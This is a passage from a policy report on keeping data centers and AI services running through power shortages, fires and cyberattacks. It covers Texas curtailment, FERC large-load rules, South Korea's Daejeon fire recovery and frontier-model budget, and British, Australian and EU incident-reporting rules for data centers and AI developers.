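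A company could store two days of diesel on site, at considerable expense. After that it would need deliveries, perhaps over icy roads, while hospitals and water utilities were ordering from the same suppliers. Diesel generators can power a large campus through a few hours of shortage on a very cold evening, but most of the computers will have to stop in an outage that lasts a week or more.

### Which computers should stay on

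A campus can shut down some of its computing and keep the rest running. Suppose that 50 megawatts of the 1-gigawatt campus's load supports forecasting software for a grid operator and an AI service that hospitals use. The figures in this table are illustrative and include cooling.

| Work | Power | What happens in a shortage |
|---|---|---|
| Training new models | 600 megawatts | Saves its progress and pauses first |
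| Ordinary requests | 350 megawatts | Move to other regions or slow down, then stop |
| Hospital and grid services | 50 megawatts | Keep running, on generators if necessary |

Pausing training would free 600 megawatts without burning any diesel. If the shortage worsened and only the vital services stayed on, they would need about 170,000 gallons of diesel for 48 hours. A two-day fuel supply for the whole campus would last those services 40 days.

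Texas law already gives data centers some ability to keep vital computing running during a curtailment. A large site with backup generators can either run them or use less power, so its owner could plausibly keep the vital 50 megawatts on generators and shut down the rest. Sites such as Crusoe's have to disconnect from the grid completely, but they could also keep a small part of their computing on backup power. Neither arrangement depends on critical infrastructure status.

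Ranking workloads is hard to put into practice. A utility can switch off a circuit but cannot see which computers on it are serving a hospital, so vital services would need their own circuits or software controls tested by an outside engineer. AI companies would also have a reason to label ordinary work as vital, so regulators could limit the protected share of each site and ask hospitals to confirm which services they rely on. The grid operator would have to cut power in stages to avoid a sudden loss of load like the one in Virginia in 2024.

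Pausing training costs money because expensive chips sit idle. Texas could pay for some of this idle time through the reductions in electricity use it buys under Senate Bill 6. Companies that accepted unpaid interruptions in return for a faster grid connection have a weaker claim to compensation.

Many vital AI services would do better to move to a data center in another region during a curtailment. If a hospital's AI requests can go there, the local campus can shut down completely and leave its power to the hospital. Texas is also helping hospitals, nursing homes and water utilities install backup power through a program described in the Public Utility Commission of Texas's *PUC of Texas Adopts Rule for Texas Backup Power Package Program* (2026). Local generators can keep a hospital's lights and ventilators running, but they cannot keep a remote AI service online.

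The case for protected supply therefore applies only to particular functions that cannot move in time. In this example, giving the whole campus priority would also protect 950 megawatts of less urgent work, possibly at the expense of people's heating.

### The PJM shortfall and federal docket RM26-4

These choices will come up more often if demand keeps growing faster than supply. PJM, the largest US grid operator, holds auctions to secure enough power plants for future years. Its December 2025 auction, for the year beginning in June 2027, fell 6,623 megawatts short of its reliability target, leaving expected reserves of 14.8 percent instead of the target of 20 percent. The shortfall leaves less spare capacity for an extreme day or an unexpected plant failure, though it does not make blackouts certain.

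Data centers are a large part of the expected growth. The Department of Energy cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that data centers could use 11.8 percent of US electricity by the end of the decade, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3 percent. The International Energy Agency projected in 2025 that data centers worldwide would use about 945 terawatt-hours in 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024. Both projections depend on how many chips companies install and how efficiently the chips run. Texas's queue shows that companies can plan far more than they eventually build.

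In October 2025 Wright directed FERC to consider new rules for connecting large customers to high-voltage lines. FERC took up the proposal in docket RM26-4. States usually oversee these connections, so a national rule would have shifted authority over them to the federal government.

FERC's main step since then was a June 18, 2026 order requiring PJM and five other grid operators to defend their rules for large customers or propose better ones. The order did not include ERCOT because its grid is largely outside FERC's authority. All six operators had filed proposals by December 1, according to Holland & Knight's *RTOs/ISOs Answer FERC's Large-Load Orders* (2026). The proposals include flexible service for customers who can use less power on request, but they differ on curtailment, costs and whether a project must bring its own power supply.

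FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for connecting large customers in October, as Utility Dive's *FERC OKs Duke large-load transmission rules* (2026) reports. Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* summarizes the argument of the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive, who doubt that the regional approach will work, partly because they do not consider the grid operators independent or disinterested. They also note that some developers are bypassing the grid with their own power projects.

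Regional rules can suit local conditions, but a national AI service may run in several regions, and its provider could face different notice periods and duties to cut power in each. Someone responsible for the whole service would have to check that a widespread heat wave could not trigger cuts at its main and backup sites at the same time.

### Who pays, and who gets to refuse

New data centers can require expensive power lines and substations that last for decades. If a developer cancels or uses less power than it promised, other customers may have to pay for what the utility built. Under the White House's Ratepayer Protection Pledge, technology companies promise to build, bring or buy the power they need, pay for new delivery equipment and negotiate separate rates.

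States regulate retail electricity rates, and their rules determine how much of the pledge customers can enforce. Pennsylvania's regulator has adopted a model tariff for utilities under which a large customer pays for any upgrade that would not be needed without that customer. The customer must also commit to at least five years after its initial build-up and make minimum payments even if it uses less power. K&L Gates' *Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission Adopts Model Interconnection Tariff For Large Load Customers* (2026) notes that the model is only guidance, so the protection depends on later decisions about each utility. FERC commissioner David Rosner called consumer protections "inadequate across the country" in October, even as FERC approved new rules for Duke Energy.

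Some consumer advocates want control over supply as well as costs. The AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* recommends that cities keep the right to reduce or shut off a data center's power during emergencies such as heat waves. It also cites a proposal by state legislators from both parties to let PJM interrupt power to new data centers during peak demand. Technology companies have resisted that proposal.

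The legislators have the better plan. New data centers add to peak demand, but they could connect before new power plants are ready if they accept occasional interruptions. Separate shutoffs by individual cities would be harder to manage, because a mayor could unknowingly turn off a vital service or interfere with the grid operator's plan.

Local opposition has already stopped some projects. In July 2026, New York became the first state to impose a moratorium on large new data centers, halting permits for up to a year while regulators write standards to protect customers and the environment. According to an Atlantic Council commentary that favors faster construction, 75 major projects worth more than $130 billion faced delay or cancellation in the first three months of 2026 amid organized opposition. The commentary warns that the United States could lose its lead in AI by failing to build,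 and that China, Russia and Iran are trying to inflame the dispute, but it also describes residents' worries about bills, water and noise as legitimate.

A moratorium gives regulators time, but it doesn't reduce demand from data centers already running or establish which of them should shut down in a shortage. National security is a reason to build enough computing capacity, but not every site needs uninterrupted power for that purpose. Developers who want local support could specify the order of power cuts in their contracts, with training stopping before any household loses power.

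## South Korea: a data center fire and a cross-government response

On the evening of September 26, 2025, a fire at a government data center in Daejeon, in central South Korea, stopped 709 public information systems, including government websites and the systems that local community centers use to serve residents. The fire started in backup batteries, the kind of equipment that had protected servers in Virginia from a faulty power line. Full recovery took 95 days, until the end of December.

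### A battery move with the power still on

The National Information Resources Service, the Interior Ministry agency that runs the center, had hired contractors to relocate its lithium batteries. The contractors subcontracted the job without permission, and two firms that were not registered for electrical work dismantled the battery racks. State auditors published their findings a year later. Workers had cut the power to only one of the eight racks and had not properly insulated the cables, according to 김 (2026) in *감사원 “국정자원 화재는 총체적 인재… 무등록 업체 불법 시공*. Sparks flew between the racks and the fire spread.

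Staff called the fire service and told their superiors, but they skipped other steps in their manual, such as cutting power to the server rooms and covering equipment with waterproof sheets. They also asked firefighters to hold back on water because it might damage the network. Firefighters began spraying at 11:13 p.m., three hours after the fire started, when the batteries were already overheating out of control. The delay did not save the server room, which burned out completely. The worry about water was still reasonable, since firefighting damaged some of Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

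The agency had also missed a chance to prevent the fire. In spring 2024 it turned away fire safety inspectors, saying the server rooms were a security zone. Countries that give data centers special protection need to make sure their security rules don't keep safety inspectors out.

### Counting the stopped systems

Published counts of the affected systems differ by a factor of ten. The auditors counted 709, while ZDNet Korea reported that more than 7,000 had stopped. The February 2026 recovery plan covered 693 systems at Daejeon, according to the news agency Newspim.

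| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 709 | Systems at the Daejeon center that the fire stopped |
| 693 | Daejeon systems in the February 2026 recovery plan |
| More than 7,000 | ZDNet Korea's count of stopped systems, probably a mistake for about 700 |
| About 15,000 | All public information systems in the country, most of which the fire did not affect |

Damage estimates vary too. The agency estimated its direct losses at 59.7 billion won, 세계일보's *보안구역이라 조사 거부”… 국정자원 화재는 ‘인재(人災)’였다* reports. The auditors estimated total losses at 351.1 billion won (about $260 million), which included 101.7 billion won in direct losses and the cost of lost files, civil servants' wasted time and the trouble caused to the public.

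### Why recovery took 95 days

Only 54 of the 709 systems had a disaster recovery system, a standby that can take over when the main system fails. Staff used seven of these standbys. Another 237 systems kept their data and their backup in the same server room, so one fire could destroy both.

The agency had not backed up the Interior Ministry's G-Drive (an online file store) or the fire service's big data system, because their files were large and unstructured. Both systems lost data permanently.

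The auditors found that some top-priority systems were late to recover, according to 김 (2026), in *차단 없이 작업·매뉴얼은 PC 속에…국정자원 화재 '총체적 부실'*. The priority ranking was also flawed because it was based mainly on the number of users. A system that tracks donated organs has few users compared with a popular website, but people could die if it fails.

### The February 2026 plan

President Lee Jae-myung ordered a redesign after the fire, and a task force presented it to the National AI Strategy Committee on February 25, 2026. The task force blamed three weaknesses:

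- Safety standards were lower than at private data centers. Batteries stood alongside the servers, for example.
- Essential systems lacked live duplicates, and each agency ran whatever recovery system it had in its own way.
- Different bodies controlled budgets, operations and security standards, so nobody was in overall charge in a crisis.

The plan grades all of the roughly 15,000 systems by secrecy and by how quickly they must be restored after an outage. Confidential data stays with the government, while sensitive and open data can move to private data centers and cloud services. Agencies with recovery systems must hold a realistic drill at least once a year. The government would work on 134 recovery systems in 2026, move about 50 systems to private clouds, and close the Daejeon center by 2030.

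The task force also proposed storing the most confidential data in two new data centers in Daejeon that would run in parallel. That would protect the data from a fire in one building, but a missile attack or major flood could reach both. By October the ministry was considering new and leased sites and had not chosen a location.

### Progress by October

The Interior Ministry had regraded every system by August, with a system's effect on people's lives replacing its number of users as the main test. The targets below come from the ministry's October 2 progress report, as described by 김 in *국정자원 대전센터 2030년 폐쇄…정부 정보시스템 재해복구체계 전면 강화*.

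| Grade | Restore service within | Practice switching to the standby |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 1 hour | Every year |
| A2 | 3 to 12 hours | Every year |
| A3 | 1 to 5 days | At least every three years |
| A4 | 3 weeks | No interval announced |

There are 76 A1 systems, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Gov't targets one-hour recovery for key information systems*. Each will have a duplicate running in a separate data center.

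Building the duplicates is slower. Work on 13 priority systems, including resident registration and the government's accounting system, was due to start only in October and finish by mid-2027. The 13 include all three of the February plan's lead projects, so the 2026 target of 134 looks more like a count of projects under way than of systems that could survive another fire. The agency plans to copy the data of all its A1, A2 and A3 systems to a second site by the end of 2027, then add full standbys for the top two grades in 2028 at Daejeon and in 2030 at its centers in Gwangju and Daegu.

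Daejeon finished separating its batteries in January. A survey of 1,459 public computing sites found 56 that still had not separated theirs properly, and the ministry recommended improvements in May.

The government has changed less about who is in charge. On October 1 it ended the semi-independent status of the agency that runs the centers, which brings the agency closer to the Interior Ministry. This connects policy with operations, but the task force wanted to combine both with budget and security powers, which the change does not do by itself.

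### The infrastructure council

South Korea's National Security Office, which advises the president, held the first meeting of a council on the resilience of core infrastructure on March 9, 2026, eight days after the first drone strike on Amazon's data centers. Oh Hyun-joo, one of the office's deputy directors, chaired the meeting. The ministries for finance, science, foreign affairs, industry, energy and shipping attended, along with the National Intelligence Service.

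The Middle East war was the immediate concern. Officials discussed buying oil and gas from more countries, checking the safety of storage sites, monitoring events in the region in real time and expanding the power grid. They also discussed a safety system for undersea cables and data centers, according to 아시아경제's *청와대 안보실, 에너지·물류·디지털 '범정부 인프라 강화 협의체' 출범*.

Putting energy, shipping and computing before the same officials makes sense for a country that imports its oil and gas by sea. But the council's announced role is to review risks and coordinate policy, and the announcement didn't mention a budget or the power to give orders. The published list of members also omits the Interior Ministry, which runs the government's data centers, although the list may be incomplete. Little public information is available about what the council has done since March.

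### Mythos Preview and dependence on foreign models

Planning after the fire had focused on batteries and backups. In April, Claude Mythos Preview, which is good at finding software flaws, added a new threat. The National Intelligence Service began checking public agencies' security in May because of Mythos and similar models. After attacks on financial companies in the fall, the agency asked roughly 2,100 national and local bodies to urgently check their own security, according to 세계일보's *AI 해킹 대응 ‘사이버보안 차르’ 만든다*.

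The US export controls on Anthropic's newer models in June raised a different worry, about reliance on foreign models. At a July meeting, Lee compared this reliance to having your gate guarded by someone else, who might take offense, throw it open and leave. OhmyNews reported that Science Minister Bae Kyung-hoon proposed to address the problem in two stages. Korean companies would train a security model by the end of the year, and the government would then back a frontier model to match Mythos.

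In October Bae told lawmakers that South Korea had no access to Mythos. The country therefore risked losing access to other foreign models that it already used or might later rely on. Attackers might also get strong models before South Korea's defenders did.

A domestic model would help only if it were good enough for hospitals, banks and security teams to use. In July Bae suggested that about 10,000 advanced chips could let Korean developers match Mythos. Each company in the existing program then had 753. By October he was more cautious, telling lawmakers that resources alone do not produce such a model. The chips would also come from Nvidia, an American company, so the US government could still restrict the supply.

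Downloadable models are a cheaper safeguard for many vital functions, because no foreign government can switch off a copy already running on a Korean server. They lag behind frontier models in cybersecurity, but that matters more to a security team than to a clerk summarizing files. The government could find out which services need a frontier model before paying for one on security grounds.

### The cost of a "strategic asset"

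Bae called a frontier model a national strategic asset that South Korea must secure. The government's 2027 budget proposal set aside 3.85 trillion won for 10,000 of Nvidia's next-generation chips and 800 billion won for training data, according to *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조* (서, 2026). Those two items make up nearly all of the 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) that became the focus of the dispute in parliament.

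Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, objected to a plan that could combine about 5 trillion won of public money with 11 trillion from private investors. He argued that a company with 16 trillion won in capital could become a monopoly favoring particular interests. He also complained that the ministry had refused three requests for planning documents (이, 2026, *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다*). Another opposition lawmaker, Kim Jang-kyum, asked why the country should spend more than 4 trillion won chasing a model it could not even use.

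Bae replied that the ministry had changed the plan to avoid favoritism. It had first considered giving the work to the two eventual winners of an existing program, which supplies each company with roughly 1,000 chips. Because the new project would supply more than 10,000, the ministry decided to hold a new competition and invest in the winner instead of giving it a grant.

An open competition deals with part of the complaint, but it does not settle who would control the company or how large the public's share would be. Bae said in October that the ministry had not decided either.

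Opposition members of the budget committee promised on November 4 to cut the funding heavily. Five days later, Park criticized moving it from the general budget to a new Future Response Fund, which he said could let the company operate without parliamentary oversight (세계일보's *‘미래기금 여유자금’ 104조 놓고 “빚투” “재정안정화*). Parliament passed the budget on December 2 after the main parties reached a deal. They cut the fund's projects from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won and lowered the share of spending the government can change on its own from 30 to 20 percent, which partly addresses the concern about oversight. In its account of the deal, *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'* (조, 2026) gives no separate figure for the frontier model.

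### Exemptions from grid review

South Korea's ministries also disagree about how closely to examine new data centers. In designated areas, anyone planning to use at least 10 megawatts must submit a study of the effect on the grid. Permanent rules took effect in November after a two-year pilot. Technical matters, such as spare power capacity, count for 55 points and social and economic ones for 45, according to Yulchon's *Enactment Of The Operating Rules For Power System Impact Assessments* (2026).

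The energy ministry raised the pass mark for data centers in the Seoul region from 70 to 75. Companies objected that no other industry faced the higher mark (이 (2026), in *데이터센터 수도권 진입장벽 더 높인다*). Then, on November 20, the science ministry published a draft decree that would exempt AI data centers of up to 50 megawatts outside that region from the power grid impact assessment (강 (2026), in *비수도권 AIDC 50㎿ 이하 전평 면제…인정 기준도 구체화*). The ministry had argued for a limit of 100 megawatts, and companies wanted an even higher one.

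Both measures sensibly push data centers away from crowded Seoul. The exemption is harder to justify because several small sites can strain the same lines as much as one large campus. The size threshold in NERC's draft standards has the same problem. Data centers account for 93 percent of the power demand in review applications, according to 최 (2026), in *AIDC '알박기' 막아야”…전력계통평가 신청 물량 93%가 데이터센터*. A better rule would exempt small sites only until their combined demand in an area reached a limit.

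The energy ministry is also writing a technical code for AI data centers, due by the end of the year, that would cover ride-through. Cho Kyoung-tae, an opposition lawmaker, wants projects already under way to be exempt. He argues that parliament forced data centers onto the national grid when it dropped a provision letting them buy power directly from gas plants, so it is unfair to then make connection harder (서, in *전기는 국가망으로 받으라더니"…AI 데이터센터 새 규제 논란*). His concern about cost is reasonable, since new equipment can take space from servers. But the disconnections in Virginia came from existing data centers, so a grace period would be safer than a permanent exemption.

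### One system or several programs

On November 3 Lee told his cabinet to consider a "cybersecurity czar," a body with authority to coordinate security across government and private companies. One of his reasons was the theft of $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance days earlier. The body did not yet exist on December 3, when he asked officials to speed up its creation and called for a single system covering detection, information sharing, response and recovery, according to 세계일보's *李 “사이버 보안은 핵심 안보”… ‘차르’ 구성 속도 주문*.

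| Program | Lead | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery of public information systems | Interior Ministry | Grading finished; most duplicates due between 2027 and 2030 |
| Infrastructure council | National Security Office | First met in March |
| Survey of civilian, public and military computer systems | National Security Office | Under way since August |
| Frontier model | Science ministry | Company structure undecided at last report |
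| Grid review and technical code | Energy ministry | Review rules in force; code still in preparation |
| Cybersecurity chief | President's office | Under discussion |

These programs run in parallel, with some coordination at the top. The National Security Office leads two of them, and the holder of the same deputy director's post led both the infrastructure council in March and the November meeting on the computer survey (이데일리's *안보실, 민·관·군 IT 자산관리 점검…사이버 취약점 조기 확보 추진* (2026)). But the energy and science ministries have pursued conflicting aims on grid review, and the president still describes the government's security functions as scattered. A cybersecurity chief could coordinate the digital programs but would not necessarily have authority over fires, fuel or power cuts.

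The new grades are the most useful part of the Korean response because they set priorities before a crisis. In the Gulf, Amazon had to ration computing without any public ranking of vital customers. South Korea now has such a ranking for government systems, with recovery times. The ranking does not cover private AI services that hospitals rely on, and the published plans contain no instruction for grid operators to use the grades when deciding whose power to cut.

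### Legal status

South Korea designates individual computing sites. The National Pension Service's data center is "national core infrastructure," according to 이데일리's *국민연금공단, 인공지능으로 ICT센터 화재 감시한다* (2026). A separate category covers major information and communications facilities. There is no public sign that the government has designated AI data centers or AI models as a class, although a particular data center could hold either status.

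The AI data center law that parliament passed in May is meant to promote the industry. Bae described a frontier model as a "strategic asset", which is not a legal category. When Lee asked for stronger protection of core infrastructure in November, he named communications, energy and finance (프레시안's *李대통령 "국내외 잇단 해킹공격, '사이버보안 차르' 검토*).

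## Britain and Australia: countries that have already designated data centers

Unlike the United States and South Korea, Britain and Australia have designated data centers as a class of critical infrastructure. Britain announced the designation in September 2024 but is still passing the law that would attach duties to it. Australia added data centers to its critical infrastructure law in December 2021 and phased in the duties over the next two years. Neither country has given AI models the same status, so a developer that rents computing power may fall outside rules written for data center owners.

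### Britain's 2024 designation

On September 12, 2024, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle classed data centers as "critical national infrastructure," alongside water, energy and the emergency services. According to the UK government's *Data centres to be given massive boost and protections from cyber criminals*, this was the first such designation since space and defense in 2015.

The British government said it designated data centers as critical national infrastructure because they hold health records and financial data whose loss would hurt the public, and because the status would reassure companies thinking of building in Britain. The announcement did not mention AI, though it came on the same day that the government welcomed a proposed £3.75 billion data center in Hertfordshire.

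Kyle illustrated the danger with the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which disrupted software at 60 percent of family doctors' practices. The example was weak, because a security company's faulty update had crashed its customers' computers, and better protection for data centers would not have prevented that.

The government simultaneously set up a team of senior officials to watch for threats to data centers, gave operators priority access to agencies such as the National Cyber Security Centre, and promised to coordinate the emergency services during an incident. That coordination could matter a great deal after a fire or an attack. In the Gulf, for example, Amazon had to wait for permission to turn a building's power back on.

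The status covers both the data center buildings and the cloud companies that use them. It gave companies help without requiring anything of them, and the data center company Equinix and the trade group techUK both welcomed it. Freshfields' *UK plans major cyber security reforms* points out that data centers still had no minimum legal requirements for cybersecurity or resilience. In practice, the British designation resembled the American kind in that it gave companies a contact in government and better access to advice. CyberScoop cited the British designation when Congress discussed a similar step in April 2026.

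### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

The duties depend on the UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025). Ministers introduced it on November 12, 2025, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025). Macfarlanes' *Portfolio Company Briefing* (2026) reports that it had reached its final parliamentary stages by December 4, 2026, but it was not yet law.

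The bill would extend 2018 regulations that cover energy, transport, health care, drinking water and some digital services, including cloud computing. The UK government's *Summary of the Bill* and Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* give the main terms for data centers.

| Subject | Terms |
|---|---|
| Size | At least 1 megawatt of computing equipment, or 10 megawatts if the owner uses the site only for its own needs |
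| Location of the company | Anywhere, if it provides the service in Britain |
| Regulator | Ofcom, which also regulates communications |
| Security | "Appropriate and proportionate" measures against hacking, power failures, equipment faults and physical damage |
| Reporting | First notice within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, to the regulator and the National Cyber Security Centre together |
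| Warning customers | Required if the incident has probably affected them |
| Ministers' powers | Orders to regulators or companies to act against an imminent threat to national security |

The 1-megawatt threshold is much lower than those in the Texas and South Korean electricity rules, which makes sense because a data center too small to strain the grid can still hold a hospital's records. But size is a crude measure of importance, as were the user counts that South Korea relied on before its fire.

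The bill would also make companies report attacks earlier. At present, regulators hear about an incident only if it has already caused significant disruption. Under the bill, companies would also have to report intrusions that could cause such disruption, such as hackers waiting inside a hospital's network before locking the staff out. An operator that found intruders like Volt Typhoon's in its systems would have to report them before anything stopped working. The duty to warn customers would help too, since Amazon was slow to tell its Gulf customers about the drones.

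Penalties would rise with a company's turnover, according to Pinsent Masons' *New cyber obligations for tech suppliers and data centres*. As introduced, the bill set the maximum for serious breaches at £17 million or 4 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For the largest cloud companies, 4 percent would be billions of pounds.

Ministers would gain the power to update the rules as soon as the bill becomes law, but the data center duties, the reporting deadlines and the power to give orders would take effect only after further regulations. The government planned to consult companies on those regulations first. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026) expects the bill to have little practical effect until around 2028, about four years after the designation.

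The bill does not cover government departments, and a recent attack has made that omission harder to defend. In late November 2026, hackers hit the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits and state pensions. Some services were still offline a week later, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham called the attack "AI-enabled," according to Nation.Cymru's *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*. Burnham ordered a rapid review of every department's defenses. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* also promises an amendment to the bill, but the amendment commits the government only to reviewing whether its own services should follow the rules. The South Korean fire is a good reason to include them, since the systems that lacked backups were the government's own.

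### Objections on cost and overlap

The government estimates that the whole bill will cost less than £150 million a year and that cyberattacks cost British businesses £14.7 billion a year. The rules would therefore pay for themselves if they prevented about 1 percent of those losses. This comparison favors the bill, because most of the losses fall on businesses that the bill does not cover.

In June 2024 hackers attacked Synnovis, a company that runs blood tests for the National Health Service. The attack forced hospitals to postpone more than 11,000 appointments and procedures and contributed to a patient's death. Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* puts the cost of the attack at £32.7 million. Preventing five such attacks a year would cover the bill's estimated cost, even without counting any lives saved.

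The more specific complaint is that a cloud company that owns its data centers could be regulated twice under the bill, once for its cloud service and once for the building, and would answer to two regulators for the same fault. Microsoft has asked the government to exclude data centers that exist only to run another regulated service.

The government has generally responded to such concerns by promising to settle the details in consultation and give companies time to adjust. Microsoft is right that filing two reports on the same fault would waste effort during an emergency. But the exclusion it proposes would remove some of the country's largest data centers from Ofcom's oversight. A single report that both regulators accept would avoid much of the duplication while keeping those data centers under Ofcom.

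Regulators could also recover their full costs from the companies they oversee, though they would have to show how they spend the money. Recovering costs this way would spare them the funding shortage that American lead agencies face.

Singapore chose a stricter approach. On October 7, 2026, its parliament passed a law that requires large data centers, about two-thirds of the country's 70 sites, to obtain a license. The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules* reports that licensed companies must plan for fire, flood, power cuts and badly configured systems, and can be fined up to 10 percent of their Singapore turnover. Several lawmakers asked whether the rules would drive investment to rival countries. The government replied that clear rules give businesses certainty.

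### Who is covered in Australia

Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 at first covered only electricity, gas, water and ports. Parliament widened it in December 2021 to 11 sectors, including "data storage or processing."

Most of the duties apply only to the sector's critical assets, and whether a data center is critical depends on its customers rather than its power capacity. A commercial data center qualifies if it mainly serves governments, or if it mainly holds "business critical data" for companies that run other critical infrastructure. Such data includes personal information about at least 20,000 people and the information needed to operate a vital system. In the second case, the data center qualifies only if its owner knows it holds such data, so the act requires those companies to tell the owner.

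This fits the purpose of designation better than a size threshold does. It covers a small site that stores a power company's control data but may exclude a huge campus that only trains new models. But a company's status can change when it signs or loses a customer, and the government depends on the companies to track these changes.

Owners of critical data centers have three main duties:

- They give the government details of who owns and controls the site, for a confidential register.
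- They keep a written risk program that covers hackers, disloyal staff, suppliers, physical attack and natural disasters. The board has to approve a report on it every year.
- They report cyber incidents to the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's cyber intelligence agency. The deadline is 12 hours if the incident has seriously disrupted essential goods or services, and 72 hours if the effect is smaller.

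The 12-hour deadline is half as long as Britain's planned one, but the maximum penalty for failing to report is less than A$100,000, a trivial sum for a large cloud provider.

The home affairs minister can also declare the most important assets "systems of national significance." The government can then require their owners to write response plans, hold exercises and test for weaknesses. The declarations are secret, so an attacker cannot use them as a list of targets. The secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether the minister has chosen well.

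### Australia's last-resort power to step in

In a serious cyber incident, the Australian government can make a company hand over information or order it to take particular steps. If those measures are not enough, the home affairs minister can have the Signals Directorate enter the company's systems. The directorate's staff can then copy or change data, install software and disconnect machines, but they cannot attack the hackers in return.

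Entry is allowed only if the incident puts the country's defense, national security, or social or economic stability at serious risk. The company must be unwilling or unable to deal with the incident, an order to the company must be unlikely to work, and there must be no practical way to respond under another law. The prime minister and the defense minister must both agree.

Microsoft told a parliamentary review that government staff who did not know a company's systems could make a crisis worse. This objection is strong for AI data centers, because their software is unusual and few outsiders have run their equipment. The government answered that it would use the power only as a last resort. In September 2021 parliament's intelligence and security committee recommended passing the emergency powers quickly and leaving the risk programs for more discussion with industry, and parliament did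 so.

The power of entry appears to have gone unused in its first three years. It can still be useful, because a company may cooperate sooner if it knows that officials could take over. But the first big test of the emergency powers went badly. It came in late 2022, when hackers stole the personal data of millions of customers from the phone company Optus and the health insurer Medibank. In February 2023 the home affairs minister, Clare O'Neil, called the law "bloody useless" in such an incident.

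The powers were designed to stop an attack in progress, but by the time the government got involved, the thieves already had the data. Officials needed to deal with the consequences, for example by replacing identity documents and warning banks. In November 2024 parliament allowed the government to use its powers to demand information and give orders when dealing with the effects of an incident, and in other emergencies, including physical ones. The power to enter a company's systems still covers only cyber incidents.

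Britain's planned power is more limited. Ministers could give a company orders but could not send an agency into its computers. That is probably enough for AI, because a data center's own engineers will nearly always know better than an intelligence agency how to shut down or isolate thousands of chips. Officials can help more by sharing what they know about the attacker.

### A theft of model weights from a rented data center

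Suppose an AI developer rents chips in a commercial data center. A thief logs in with an employee's stolen password and copies the model weights. The data center's power, cooling and network work normally throughout, and customers notice nothing.

| Rules | Must the data center report? | Must the developer report? |
|---|---|---|
| Britain today | No | No |
| Britain under the bill | Probably not, unless the thief also got into the data center's own systems | Probably not |
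| Australia | Possibly, to the Signals Directorate within 72 hours, if the site is a critical asset | Probably not |
| European Union | Probably not, unless the theft seriously affects its own service | Yes, within five days, if the developer has signed the EU's code of practice |

The British bill does not cover the theft because the thief used the developer's account rather than a flaw in the data center. The data center's owner may never learn of it. If the thief had broken in through the data center's management software instead, the owner might have to tell Ofcom and the National Cyber Security Centre within 24 hours and warn the developer.

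The result could also change if the developer owned the building, because a developer with its own data center of 10 megawatts or more would be a regulated operator with a duty to report serious intrusions. The stolen weights would endanger the public equally in both cases, so it makes little sense for the duty to depend on who owns the building.

The British bill could reach a developer in one other way. Regulators could designate a "critical supplier" to an essential service if disruption of its supplies would probably have a significant effect on the economy or daily life, as Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* explains. A developer whose model many hospitals relied on might qualify, but the regulator would first have to find out that they relied on it. The test also concerns a supplier that stops delivering, and a developer that has lost a copy of its weights can still deliver as before.

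Hospitals and power companies could also put reporting duties in their contracts with suppliers. The UK government intends to specify how regulated companies must manage risks from their suppliers, and gives contract terms and security checks as examples. A hospital could require its AI supplier to tell it about a theft, but the hospital would not have to tell the government unless its own services were at risk.

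Australia's rules come closer to covering the theft, because a reportable incident includes harm to the confidentiality of information stored in a critical asset, even if nothing stops working. But the rules apply only if the site serves certain kinds of customers, and the reporting deadline starts only when the site's owner becomes aware of the incident. In this example the developer is most likely to notice the theft, but the act places no clear duty on it. The Medicare breach exposed the same gap.

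### Europe's separate rules for data centers and developers

The European Union regulates the two kinds of company separately. Its NIS2 directive, which sets network security duties for important industries, covers most medium-sized and large data center companies. They must warn a national authority about a significant incident within 24 hours, send a fuller notice within 72 hours and deliver a final report within a month. Britain added data centers to its bill to match NIS2, according to Mondaq, although Travers Smith's *The UK's new Cyber Security and Resilience Bill* describes the bill as narrower and less prescriptive.

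According to TechRadar's *Why kill switches won't contain AI incidents*, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to keep assessing and reducing the risks, protect the model and its infrastructure from attack, and report serious incidents promptly.

The act defines a serious incident mainly by the harm it leads to, such as a death or a disruption of critical infrastructure, so a quiet theft of weights does not clearly qualify. But a code of practice published in July 2025 lists the theft of weights as a breach that developers should report within five days. The deadline is two days if an incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. Signing the code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign must still show in some other way that they meet the act's requirements.

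The European approach suits this case best of the three because it puts the duty to report on the company that knows about the theft. Five days is too long, though, because a thief can start using a stolen model within hours. Hospitals and utilities would benefit from an early warning that someone could now run the model without safeguards. If data centers can send a short first notice within 24 hours, developers can too, and they can add the details later.

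### Why Britain has held back from regulating developers

The British government moved partway toward rules for developers in response to the summer's breaches by AI agents. AI Minister Kanishka Narayan said it was "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer something like the Australian breach, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026) reported that ministers planned to change legislation and incident response.

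On October 19 the UK government proposed an amendment to help it learn how AI incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* notes that regulations would follow, written after consultation with industry.

Commentators disagree about how far the plans reach. Before the amendment appeared, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research group, warned that reporting rules might bind only the "victims" that run essential services, not AI companies. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the new clause as giving the government very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products.

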